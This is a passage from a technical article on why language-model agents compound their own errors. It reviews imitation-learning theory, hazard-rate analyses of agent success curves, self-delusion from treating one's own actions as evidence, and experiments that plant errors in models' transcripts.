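For a coding agent, u depends partly on the workspace. If one command can undo a bad edit, u is small. But the agent also has to be reliable in the messy situations it creates, and a low error rate on an expert's tidy transcripts doesn't show that it will be. One response is to train the policy in situations it reaches itself, as the DAgger algorithm does. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to coding agents. It doesn't help in every case, however. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, a learner that can ask the expert questions does no better than one that copies recordings.

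More recent theory suggests that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic, because it keeps ε fixed while T grows. A 200-step recording contains twice as many examples as a 100-step one. If the same rule applies at every step, the policy can learn it from all of them, so its error rate per step may halve when the length doubles. The chance that it departs from the expert during the episode, roughly Tε, then stays the same. If the maximum reward that can be lost in an episode is also fixed, the expected loss of reward doesn't grow with length. Experiments with cloned policies found this pattern in two environments, and in one, an Atari game, the policies did slightly better as episodes got longer.

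This may not carry over to long agent tasks. The eightieth step of a bug fix often requires something different from the tenth, so a longer recording may contain new problems as well as more practice on old ones.

### Two error rates

The bounds cover the worst case. For a more typical picture of contamination, suppose that an agent gets 1% of steps wrong while its work is free of errors, and 5% of steps wrong once there is an error in it. (The two rates that Arbuzov and colleagues use are for different kinds of token, whereas here the rate for any step depends on what came before.) Before step t, the chance that the agent has already made an error is 1 − 0.99^(t−1). Over 100 steps we therefore expect

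```
sum over t = 1 … 100 of  [ 0.01 + 0.04 × (1 − 0.99^(t−1)) ]  ≈  2.5 errors
```

compared with 1.0 if the rate had stayed at 1%. Now suppose that the agent also has a 20% chance at each step of noticing that something is wrong and repairing everything, which brings it back to the 1% rate. The expected number of errors falls to about 1.2.

| Steps | Errors at a constant 1% | Errors with contamination | Errors with contamination and repair | Chance of a flawless run |
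|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 37% |
| 500 | 5.0 | 21 | 5.9 | 0.7% |

The chance of a flawless run is 0.99^100 = 37% in all three cases, with or without contamination, because the 5% error rate applies only after a first error. If a benchmark fails an agent for any error, its scores cannot measure whether one error leads to more.

The difference shows up in tasks that can tolerate one error but not two. The agent passes 74% of such 100-step tasks at a constant 1% error rate per step, but only 46% with contamination. Researchers who want to detect contamination should therefore count errors, or at least use tasks that don't fail at the first one.

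Repair matters even more if the grader looks only at the final state. With a 20% chance of repair per step, about 95% of runs end with no errors in the agent's work, although only 37% are error-free throughout. The 95% figure hardly depends on contamination, because a repair in this model fixes everything at once. If the agent had to find and fix each error separately, errors that caused further errors would leave it with more to fix.

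Repair also matters more as tasks get longer. Without it, the agent will almost certainly make an error at some point and then work at the 5% rate for the rest of the episode. An agent that repairs its errors spends only about 5% of its steps at that rate, however long the task.

### What success curves show

The error rates of real agents are unknown, so researchers try to infer them from how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, to an early set of METR's results. Survival analysis centers on the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next moment given success so far. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of the time a human would need for the task, which gives the agent a half-life like that of a radioactive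 atom. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

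In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data had replaced his curve with the more flexible Weibull curve:

```
S(t)  =  exp( −(λt)^k )
```

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, λ sets the overall failure rate, and k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly near 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37. With k at 0.6, an agent's chance of success on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon is 35%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard, but its 99% horizon is only about 1/1,200 of its 50% horizon. Ord stresses how uncertain such extreme figures are. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer.

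A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if agents don't become more reliable as they go, which would be the opposite of contamination. METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a constant 9%, with no contamination in either. The average hazard is 5% at the first step. After 20 steps, most runs on hard tasks have failed, and the hazard among the surviving runs is 2.3%. After 50 steps, it is 1.1%. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

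*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) works out how far the problem goes. METR fits the curve

```
S(t)  =  1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β )
```

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. If β is below 1, hazards that rise, fall or stay constant within each task can all produce exactly the same curve, given a suitable mixture of difficulties. If β is exactly 1, falling hazards drop out, and if it is above 1, only rising hazards remain. For the Weibull curve, the k within tasks can be any value at or above the fitted one, so a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that rises steeply during every task. In one simulation, tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty produced a fitted k of 0.53, even lower than the typical figure for real agents.

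Mixed difficulty can therefore hide contamination, but it can also look like contamination, because agents make more errors on hard tasks, both early and late. In the same invented mixture, an agent that makes an error at step 1 has an 8.2% chance of making another at step 2, compared with 4.8% for an agent that gets step 1 right.

Statistical models can partly account for task difficulty. METR's original fit treats runs as independent given how long the task takes a human. Fithian calls this assumption "certainly wrong", but adds that it doesn't necessarily make the fitted curves wrong. One of his alternative models gives each task its own hidden difficulty and allows for families of similar tasks.

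Repeated runs on the same task are more informative because the difficulty stays the same. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard λ, and the mix of hazards is the same for long and short tasks. An agent passes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt), and passes it in both of two separate runs with probability e^(−2λt), which is also its chance of passing a task of length 2t with the same hazard once. So the share of one-hour tasks it passes in both runs should equal the share of two-hour tasks it passes in a single run. A higher share of double passes would suggest that hazards rise within tasks, and a lower share would suggest that they fall.

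Rising hazards would still not prove contamination, because the last part of a task may be the hardest, or the model may handle long transcripts badly even when they contain no mistakes. If a task counts as failed at the first error, its success curve contains no information about contamination, for the same reason that flawless-run scores contain none.

### A model of retries

When an agent fails a task and tries again, the failed attempt often stays in its transcript. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) tries to estimate this contamination from published benchmark scores. It quotes a developers' blog about an agent that kept calling the same faulty web address because its earlier failures were still in the transcript.

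In Yang's model an attempt consists of T steps and fails at the first error. The error rate per step is ε₀ on the first attempt and a higher rate, ε₁, on all later ones. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T the first time and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T after that, and the chance of succeeding within K attempts is

```
P(success within K attempts)  =  1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)
```

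Yang applies this to a coding agent from the company Verdent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The agent solved 76.1% of the tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6% within three, which is 17.4 percentage points more. To account for this gap, p₁, the chance that a retry succeeds, has to be 11.3%. If each attempt takes eight steps, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on retries, a factor of 7.1.

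Yang reports that the model fits with an error below 0.001. This fit is no evidence for the model, because the first-attempt score fixes p₀, which leaves one free parameter to fit one number. For any three-attempt score from 76.1% to 98.6%, some value of p₁ would have given a match.

Differences in task difficulty explain the same two scores just as well. If the agent can never solve 18.8% of the tasks and has a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt, with no contamination, it would solve 76.1% of all tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. This explanation also has one free parameter once the first score is fixed.

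Yang's other data suggest that task difficulty matters a lot. Two more coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, started each attempt with no earlier failures in the transcript. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks on one attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have given 86.7%. OpenHands solved 26.8% and 44.1%, against a predicted 79.0%. These shortfalls of 37.2 and 34.9 points are both larger than Verdent's, although they are over five attempts instead of three. Yang attributes them to task difficulty, which the model leaves out. But difficulty presumably affects Verdent's score too, and Yang's model includes only contamination as a cause of that shortfall. Verdent's attempts also may not have shared a transcript. Yang infers that they did from the company's phrase "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", which could also describe three fresh starts.

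One of the theorems is wrong. It is supposed to give the best number of steps per attempt, T, when the agent has a fixed budget of B steps in total and so gets B/T attempts. The proof approximates the chance of failing every attempt by

```
g(T)  =  (1 − ε₀)^T × (1 − ε₁)^(B/T)
```

and looks for the T that makes g smallest. With a = −ln(1 − ε₀) and b = −ln(1 − ε₁), the logarithm of g is −aT − bB/T. Its slope is zero at T* = √(Bb/a), the value the theorem recommends. Yang gives the second derivative as +2bB/T³, which would make T* a minimum. It is actually −2bB/T³, so T* is where g is *largest*, the opposite of what the proof needs.

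The expression for g is also mistaken, because (1 − ε₀)^T is the chance that a first attempt succeeds, not that it fails. Under the exact formula for success within K attempts, the smallest possible T is always best, because shorter attempts are each more likely to succeed and the budget covers more of them. With the error rates that Yang estimates for Verdent and a budget of 24 steps, the theorem gives an optimal length of about 14 steps per attempt. The exact formula puts the success rate at that length at about 63%, compared with 81% for three attempts of eight steps and 98% for six attempts of four. In practice, a developer can't choose T so freely, since a bug that takes eight steps to fix can't be fixed in four.

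The proof that clearing the transcript before a retry improves the odds also contains a sign error, but its conclusion follows almost by definition from the model's assumption that a failed attempt can only do harm. A real failed attempt may contain a useful error message or rule out a wrong approach.

How much Verdent's agent would gain from a clean transcript depends on whether contamination or task difficulty causes its shortfall. If contamination explains the whole shortfall, clearing the transcript would raise the three-attempt score from 81.2% to 98.6%, and four clean attempts would be enough to reach 99%, compared with 28 in a shared transcript. If 18.8% of the tasks are beyond the agent, its score would stay at 81.2% however many clean attempts it had. Running the same agent on the same tasks, with and without its failed attempts in view, would show how much of the shortfall comes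 from each cause.

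## Why a model can mistake its own actions for evidence

One possible cause of contamination is that a model treats its own earlier actions as evidence about the task, as if someone better informed had taken them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and traces it to how sequence models learn, which is by predicting the next item in a recorded sequence, such as the next word of a text or a driver's next action.

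### An expert's choice and a guess

Suppose that half of all companies round half a cent up and the other half round it to the nearest even cent. A model learns from recordings of programmers who knew their company's rule and followed it 90% of the time, but the recordings never mention the rule. When a programmer in a recording writes code that rounds to even, the model can infer that the company's rule is probably to round to even. This inference is sound, and it helps the model predict what the programmer will write next.

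The same model now works as an agent for a company whose rule it can't see. It has nothing to go on, so it picks one of the two rules at random and writes code that rounds to even. The code then sits in its transcript, looking just like the code in the recordings. If the model makes the same inference as before, Bayes' rule gives

```
P(rule is even | one choice of even)   =  0.5 × 0.9  / (0.5 × 0.9  + 0.5 × 0.1 )  =  90%
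P(rule is even | two choices of even)  =  0.5 × 0.9² / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²)  ≈  99%
```

The agent has learned nothing about the company in the meantime. Such a belief would show in the agent's behavior even if the language model didn't store it anywhere. After one choice of "even", the chance of a second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, when it should still be 50%.

Without feedback, this makes the agent's errors cluster but doesn't lower its average accuracy, since each choice is still right half the time. The second choice is wrong 82% of the time if the first was wrong and 18% of the time if the first was right, so contamination is 64 percentage points. Some of this consistency is useful, because code that always applies the wrong rule is easier to repair than code that switches between rules. The harm comes mainly when the agent receives feedback and gives it too little weight.

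### Conditioning and intervening

To correct this, Ortega and colleagues treat the agent's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, here the company's rule, and let a be the action. P(θ | a) is the probability of θ after seeing an expert take action a. P(θ | do(a)) is the probability of θ when the action is set to a without knowledge of θ. A choice made without knowing the rule carries no information about it, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), which is still 50%.

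The agent can still learn from what its action leads to. If o is the result, and ∝ means "is proportional to", then

```
P(θ | a, o)      ∝  P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
P(θ | do(a), o)  ∝  P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)
```

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the chance that an expert would have taken the action.

Suppose the agent checks each piece of code against a sample statement. The check fails 80% of the time if the code uses the wrong rule and 20% of the time if it uses the right one. A failed check should therefore divide the odds of "even" by 4. But counting the agent's own choice as evidence multiplies them by 9, so the odds more than double with every failure.

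| What has happened | Belief in "even", own action as evidence | Belief in "even", own action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One choice of "even", no check | 90% | 50% |
| Two choices of "even", no checks | 99% | 50% |
| One choice, check failed | 69% | 20% |
| Two choices, both checks failed | 84% | 6% |
| Five choices, all checks failed | 98% | 0.1% |

The agent's growing confidence would make sense if it were watching an expert. A programmer who knows the rule and keeps the same code after five failed checks probably has a good reason.

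Ortega and colleagues give a similar example with a five-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses one of five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. When a pull pays nothing, the odds that the lever is the best one should fall to a third of what they were. But if the model also treats its own pull as evidence, it multiplies those odds by six, so each losing pull doubles them.

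The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With conditioning, one run chose the same wrong lever 19 times, although it gave a reward only five times, and another run also settled on a wrong lever. With interventions, each run chose the best lever in at least four of its last five pulls. These six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

### Only hidden information causes the problem

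Self-delusion arises only if something the model can't see influenced the experts' actions. If the user's instruction states the rounding rule, the agent already knows θ, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues add that the two answers differ little whenever observations reveal enough about the hidden fact.

The size of the effect also depends on how consistently the experts follow the rule. If they follow it 60% of the time, each action multiplies the odds by only 1.5, but at 99% it multiplies them by 99. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) likewise finds that hidden information matters more when the expert is nearly deterministic or when the environment's responses are highly random.

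Language models learn mostly from text by people who knew things they didn't write down. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then treats its own guess as a statement by someone who had seen the paper, and repeats the name with more confidence. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not solve this, because inferring that the writer had seen the paper is correct for the text the model learned from.

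The argument applies to a perfect predictor of human text, but a chat model may behave differently. Markers in its transcript separate its turns from the user's, so further training could teach it to give its own words less weight as evidence.

### Policies that copy their last action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a related failure, using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on recordings may learn to brake only when the light is on, because the two occur together in the data. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes.

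An agent's previous action can mislead a policy in the same way. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to a policy's input in Pong, the policy predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which policies that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert better but drove about half as far (145 versus 269 on the study's distance measure) and had about twice as many collisions.

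*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes the copycat problem, in which a policy trained to imitate an expert learns to repeat the expert's previous action. If a recorded driver waits at a red light for 50 frames and then drives for 50, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right on every frame except the one where the light changes. When the policy drives the car itself, it keeps repeating its own decision to wait and never sets off. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover the previous action from its input. In all six simulated robot tasks they tried, the policy's actions were easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's actions were from the expert's past actions, and the more predictable policies tended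 to earn less reward.

Unlike self-delusion, copying doesn't require hidden information. The policy can see the green light but has learned to rely on something else. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two can occur together. When an expert knows something that the learner can only work out gradually, a policy trained only on recordings treats its own poor early actions as the expert's and often repeats them ("latching").

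Language-model agents can mistake their own actions for evidence too. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes an agent, trained by imitation in a simulated household, that repeated the same failed action until the episode ended.

### Continuing the pattern

A simpler explanation is that a language model continues the patterns in its context. This is how in-context learning works. Given a few examples of a task in its prompt, a model does the task without any change to its weights. If the context is full of mistakes, more mistakes are a natural continuation. Sinha and colleagues connect in-context learning to self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its transcript contains its own earlier ones.

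*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a chat about data visualization in which the user asked the model to replace one method, UMAP, with another, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance setting from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when its earlier answer was removed from the context.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model learns from examples by inferring a hidden concept that they share. That concept could be how careful the author is. Suppose that 90% of authors are careful and get 2% of steps wrong, while the rest are careless and get 30% wrong. Before reading anything, the model should expect an error rate of 4.8%. After one mistake, the probability that the author is careless rises from 10% to 63%, and the expected error rate rises to about 20%. After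 two, the expected rate is 29%. A model that applied this inference to its own transcript would imitate a careless author, even if it could do the work well.

Self-delusion and pattern continuation still make different predictions:

- **The facts are visible.** Self-delusion should disappear, because the model has no reason to infer them from its own action. A pattern of errors could still have an effect.
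- **The model learns that an earlier action failed.** Under self-delusion, this counts against the action. Under pattern continuation, the mistake is still there to copy, and may even be stronger evidence of a careless author.
- **The earlier mistakes concern something unrelated.** Self-delusion about a rounding rule shouldn't cause mistakes in date formats, but a careless author would make both.

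### Tests in language models

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of self-delusion in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. In the second prompt, the model saw either its first answer or "xx", sometimes along with advice attributed to another model. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without advice, the model never changed an answer it could see. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep a visible answer.

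Self-delusion predicts a rise in confidence without new information, but two follow-up experiments fit it less well. In one, the model could see a list of 400 made-up cities and their latitudes, which contained every fact it needed. It still changed its answer only 17% of the time when its first answer was visible, compared with 33% when it was hidden. This result doesn't completely rule out self-delusion, because the model got only 76% of the questions right even with the list.

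The effect vanished when the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. Neither explanation in its simple form predicts this, since a model could treat an answer as evidence, or as a pattern to continue, no matter who wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency.

When asked which of two numbers was even, the model changed its first answer about 75% of the time if the researchers had replaced it with the wrong one, so it was not simply copying. It also overreacted to contrary advice when its first answer was hidden, moving its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. A real agent may therefore abandon a wrong rounding rule after a failed check much sooner than the table above suggests.

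*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) also found that a model's response to a mistake depends on whose turn it appears in. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models not specially trained in step-by-step reasoning, the rate of correct answers was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own turn, though the models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) had reported something similar in GPT-4, which could identify 87% of its own mistakes when asked about them separately.

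Tsui's result suggests that these models do distinguish their own words from other people's, but correct errors in their own less often. His design can't fully separate authorship from position, because the model starts a new turn after an error in the user's message but continues the same turn after its own. He attributes the gap in correction largely to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. Adding "Wait" after the model's error closed 89% of the gap.

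Other results favor pattern continuation. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20% and led to structurally similar errors. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful check of the attempt eliminated the effect. If the model were treating the attempt as an informed author's work, learning that it was wrong should have removed most of its influence.

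In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models a bandit game whose history repeated one action many times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. A model with 27 billion parameters did so only 14% of the time. This looks like copying, but self-delusion could also produce it, since in Ortega and colleagues' bandit even a losing pull strengthens the belief in that lever.

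### Why reinforcement learning might help

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own actions, including choices it made without knowing the hidden fact. If the billing agent guesses the rounding rule in 1,000 practice episodes, about 500 of the guesses are wrong, so those data give no evidence that choosing "even" makes it correct. Repeating a failed action also earns no reward, so training should discourage it.

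Douglas and colleagues tested part of this argument with a small model and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, but the last five settings changed from game to game and were hidden from it. Because the lock always opened after the experts set those switches, the model learned to predict that it would also open after its own guesses. Further training on its own games, labeled as failures when the lock stayed shut, reduced the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18 (measured as KL divergence, which is zero when the two match). The share of games it solved rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training mainly improved its predictions about whether its guesses would work.

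The evidence from language models is encouraging but mixed. After reinforcement learning, Schmied and colleagues' smallest model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, when the history contained few repetitions, but the bias stayed high when there were many. Tsui found that reasoning models corrected their own errors about as often as the user's, and in some cases more often. But o1-preview, also a reasoning model, still favored its own earlier answers in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

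It is also unclear how much of the improvement requires reinforcement learning. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, produces usable self-correction. Yet Tsui closed 76% of the gap in one model by supervised fine-tuning on just 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, so the content of the training examples may matter more than the training method.

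Rewards can also teach a model to settle on a choice too early. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandit games, some with reinforcement learning and some with expert examples. Both methods improved average results, but the trained models were more likely than the originals to stop exploring too soon and fail badly.

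## Experiments on errors left in the transcript

A transcript is plain text, so a researcher can test the effect of contamination fairly easily by planting errors in the model's earlier answers in one copy and leaving the other copy correct.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues asked chat models questions such as whether a certain number is prime. The models tended to answer yes or no before working out the answer. When they wrongly answered "no", they often justified it with a false factorization. Zhang and colleagues called this tendency to build on an earlier mistake "snowballing".

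### A sum that should be easy

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no outside knowledge and no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result.

They scored the answers in two main ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, whatever total the model started from. Suppose the true total is 58, the model has reported 57, and the next word is worth −19. An answer of 38 then counts as correct for turn accuracy, even though it is one too low, because that error was carried over from the previous total.

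Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would still have had 86% task accuracy after 15 turns. The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on.

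The models could do lookups alone or additions alone almost perfectly over many turns, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of a total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models in the same size range could reliably keep a counter that only goes up by one, so the decline also depends on how demanding each step is.

### Errors or length?

Turn accuracy could fall because the transcript contains more mistakes or simply because it is longer. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, a chosen share of which were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. With A for turn accuracy and r for the share of wrong answers in the history, the total drop splits into two parts:

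```
A(turn 1) − A(turn 100, r)  =  [ A(turn 1) − A(turn 100, 0) ]         length
                             + [ A(turn 100, 0) − A(turn 100, r) ]    contamination
```

The error-free history has as many turns as the others, so any accuracy lost with it must come from something other than past mistakes. In a made-up example, accuracy is 98% on turn 1. On turn 100, it is 90% after an error-free history and 60% after one in which half the answers are wrong. Length then accounts for 8 points of the drop and the wrong answers for the other 30.

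Both effects appeared in the experiment. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning.

Larger models were much less affected by length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

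### Models that reason before answering

Sinha and colleagues got a different result when they switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern in the context. The other possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and leaves only the totals. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

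An experiment with Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step gives the second explanation some support. These models stopped reasoning after a few turns unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the transcript, so the researchers left it there and generated faulty reasoning to go with the planted errors. The models still showed self-conditioning. However, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 also differ in training, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

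A thinking model that ignores its earlier answers and adds up all the words again will report the true total. In the example above that is 39, which is wrong under turn accuracy because 57 − 19 is 38. The thinking models' stable scores therefore suggest that either the models started from the last reported total or the scoring used the true total. If the scoring used the true total for the other models as well, they would have lost marks for correctly adding to a wrong number, and some of the measured contamination would be persistence. The published definition of turn accuracy rules out scoring against the true total, but that definition is hard to reconcile with the observation that thinking models don't look back at their earlier answers.

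Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words that a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

### Forgetting, checking and voting

Sinha and colleagues tried three remedies that require no training. A sliding window, which shows the model only its most recent turns, worked best. The smaller the window, the longer Gemma 3 12B worked before failing. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the last total and the next word. A coding agent that saw only its last few steps would lose the user's instructions. A smaller window also shortens the context and removes earlier errors at the same time, so the improvement doesn't show how much each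 change contributed.

Asking Gemma 3 to check its previous total before continuing helped at first, but the checks filled up the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without them. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved when asked to do the same, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

The third remedy was to sample several answers on each turn and take the most common one. This gave only a small improvement, even when the samples used as much text as step-by-step reasoning would have. Voting removes random slips, but it can't remove a bias that the samples share because the model read the same transcript for each one.

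### Signs of the effect in less artificial tasks

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in agents by reading a published collection of failed runs in which annotators had noted what went wrong. They estimated that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online store) and 20% in GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search). One WebShop agent, for example, got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

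These percentages are rough because the researchers judged by hand what counted as a repeated mistake. The collection also contains only failures, with no matched runs with the first mistake removed, so it can't show whether the repeated mistakes came from contamination or from the difficulty of the task.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on writing radio replies, with either their own earlier replies or the correct ones in the transcript. Averaged over all prompts, the correct history did not significantly improve the replies on the study's main measure of similarity to the reference. But under one overly detailed prompt, models that read their own history drifted away from the correct replies within ten turns and never recovered. In one case, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff, but it produced the handoff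 when given the correct history. The harm from models reading their own errors seems to have depended heavily on the prompt.

### Wrong drafts of hard problems

Cheng and colleagues studied how a failed solution in the context affects a model's attempt at a hard problem. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two general question sets, a code-reasoning test and an arithmetic puzzle.

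For each task, the drafts were wrong solutions from the three open models that did best on it. The experiment used only problems that these models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each of the 11 models tried the problems with no draft, one wrong draft or two. The model's instructions were to check each draft step by step, judge whether it was correct, and then write its own solution.

Some drops in accuracy were much larger than the usual 10 to 20 percentage points. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% without a draft to 18% with one wrong draft. Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 41% with one wrong draft and 30% with two. Only ten AIME 2024 problems met the selection rule, but the pattern was similar on the larger sets. On 653 arithmetic puzzles, Qwen3-32B fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong draft and 25% with two.

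GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 7.5 points, though Cheng and colleagues tested them only on competition mathematics because of the cost. The two Gemini models have identical scores on one competition in all three conditions. This may be a copying error, so small differences between their scores are weak evidence.

Wrong drafts did not always lower scores. One of the weakest models improved from 5% to 10% on one competition when it saw two of them, perhaps because stronger models had written the drafts and some of their steps were useful. Correct drafts generally raised scores a lot, so the models were using what they read.

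Cheng and colleagues also tested a setup closer to an agent's episode, in which GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous attempt. Its accuracy gradually declined, but rose when it instead made independent attempts and took the most common answer.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses after planting wrong answers in the model's own earlier turns. Accuracy on spatial reasoning problems fell by an average of 37% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In smaller open models, accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell by 10–42% after one wrong turn and 24–62% after five. On a science test with four options per question, 75–99% of the models' mistakes matched the planted answer after ten wrong turns, compared with about a third if the mistakes had been unrelated to it.

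### How closely new answers follow old ones

Cheng and colleagues used Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, to measure how much a new answer resembles a failed draft. The player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels a point.

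For example, with the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7, a wrong draft might be (7 + 1) × (5 + 2) = 56. Changing one plus sign to a minus gives a correct answer, (7 + 1) × (5 − 2) = 24, at a distance of 1 from the draft. A short distance from a wrong draft therefore doesn't mean that an answer is wrong.

Cheng and colleagues found that models' answers were closer, on average, to a wrong draft when the models had seen it than when they had not. This held when they removed a line from the prompt that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. The measure combines right and wrong answers, so it shows that models keep some of the draft's structure but doesn't establish that each new error is copied from the draft.

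### When the model knows the draft is wrong

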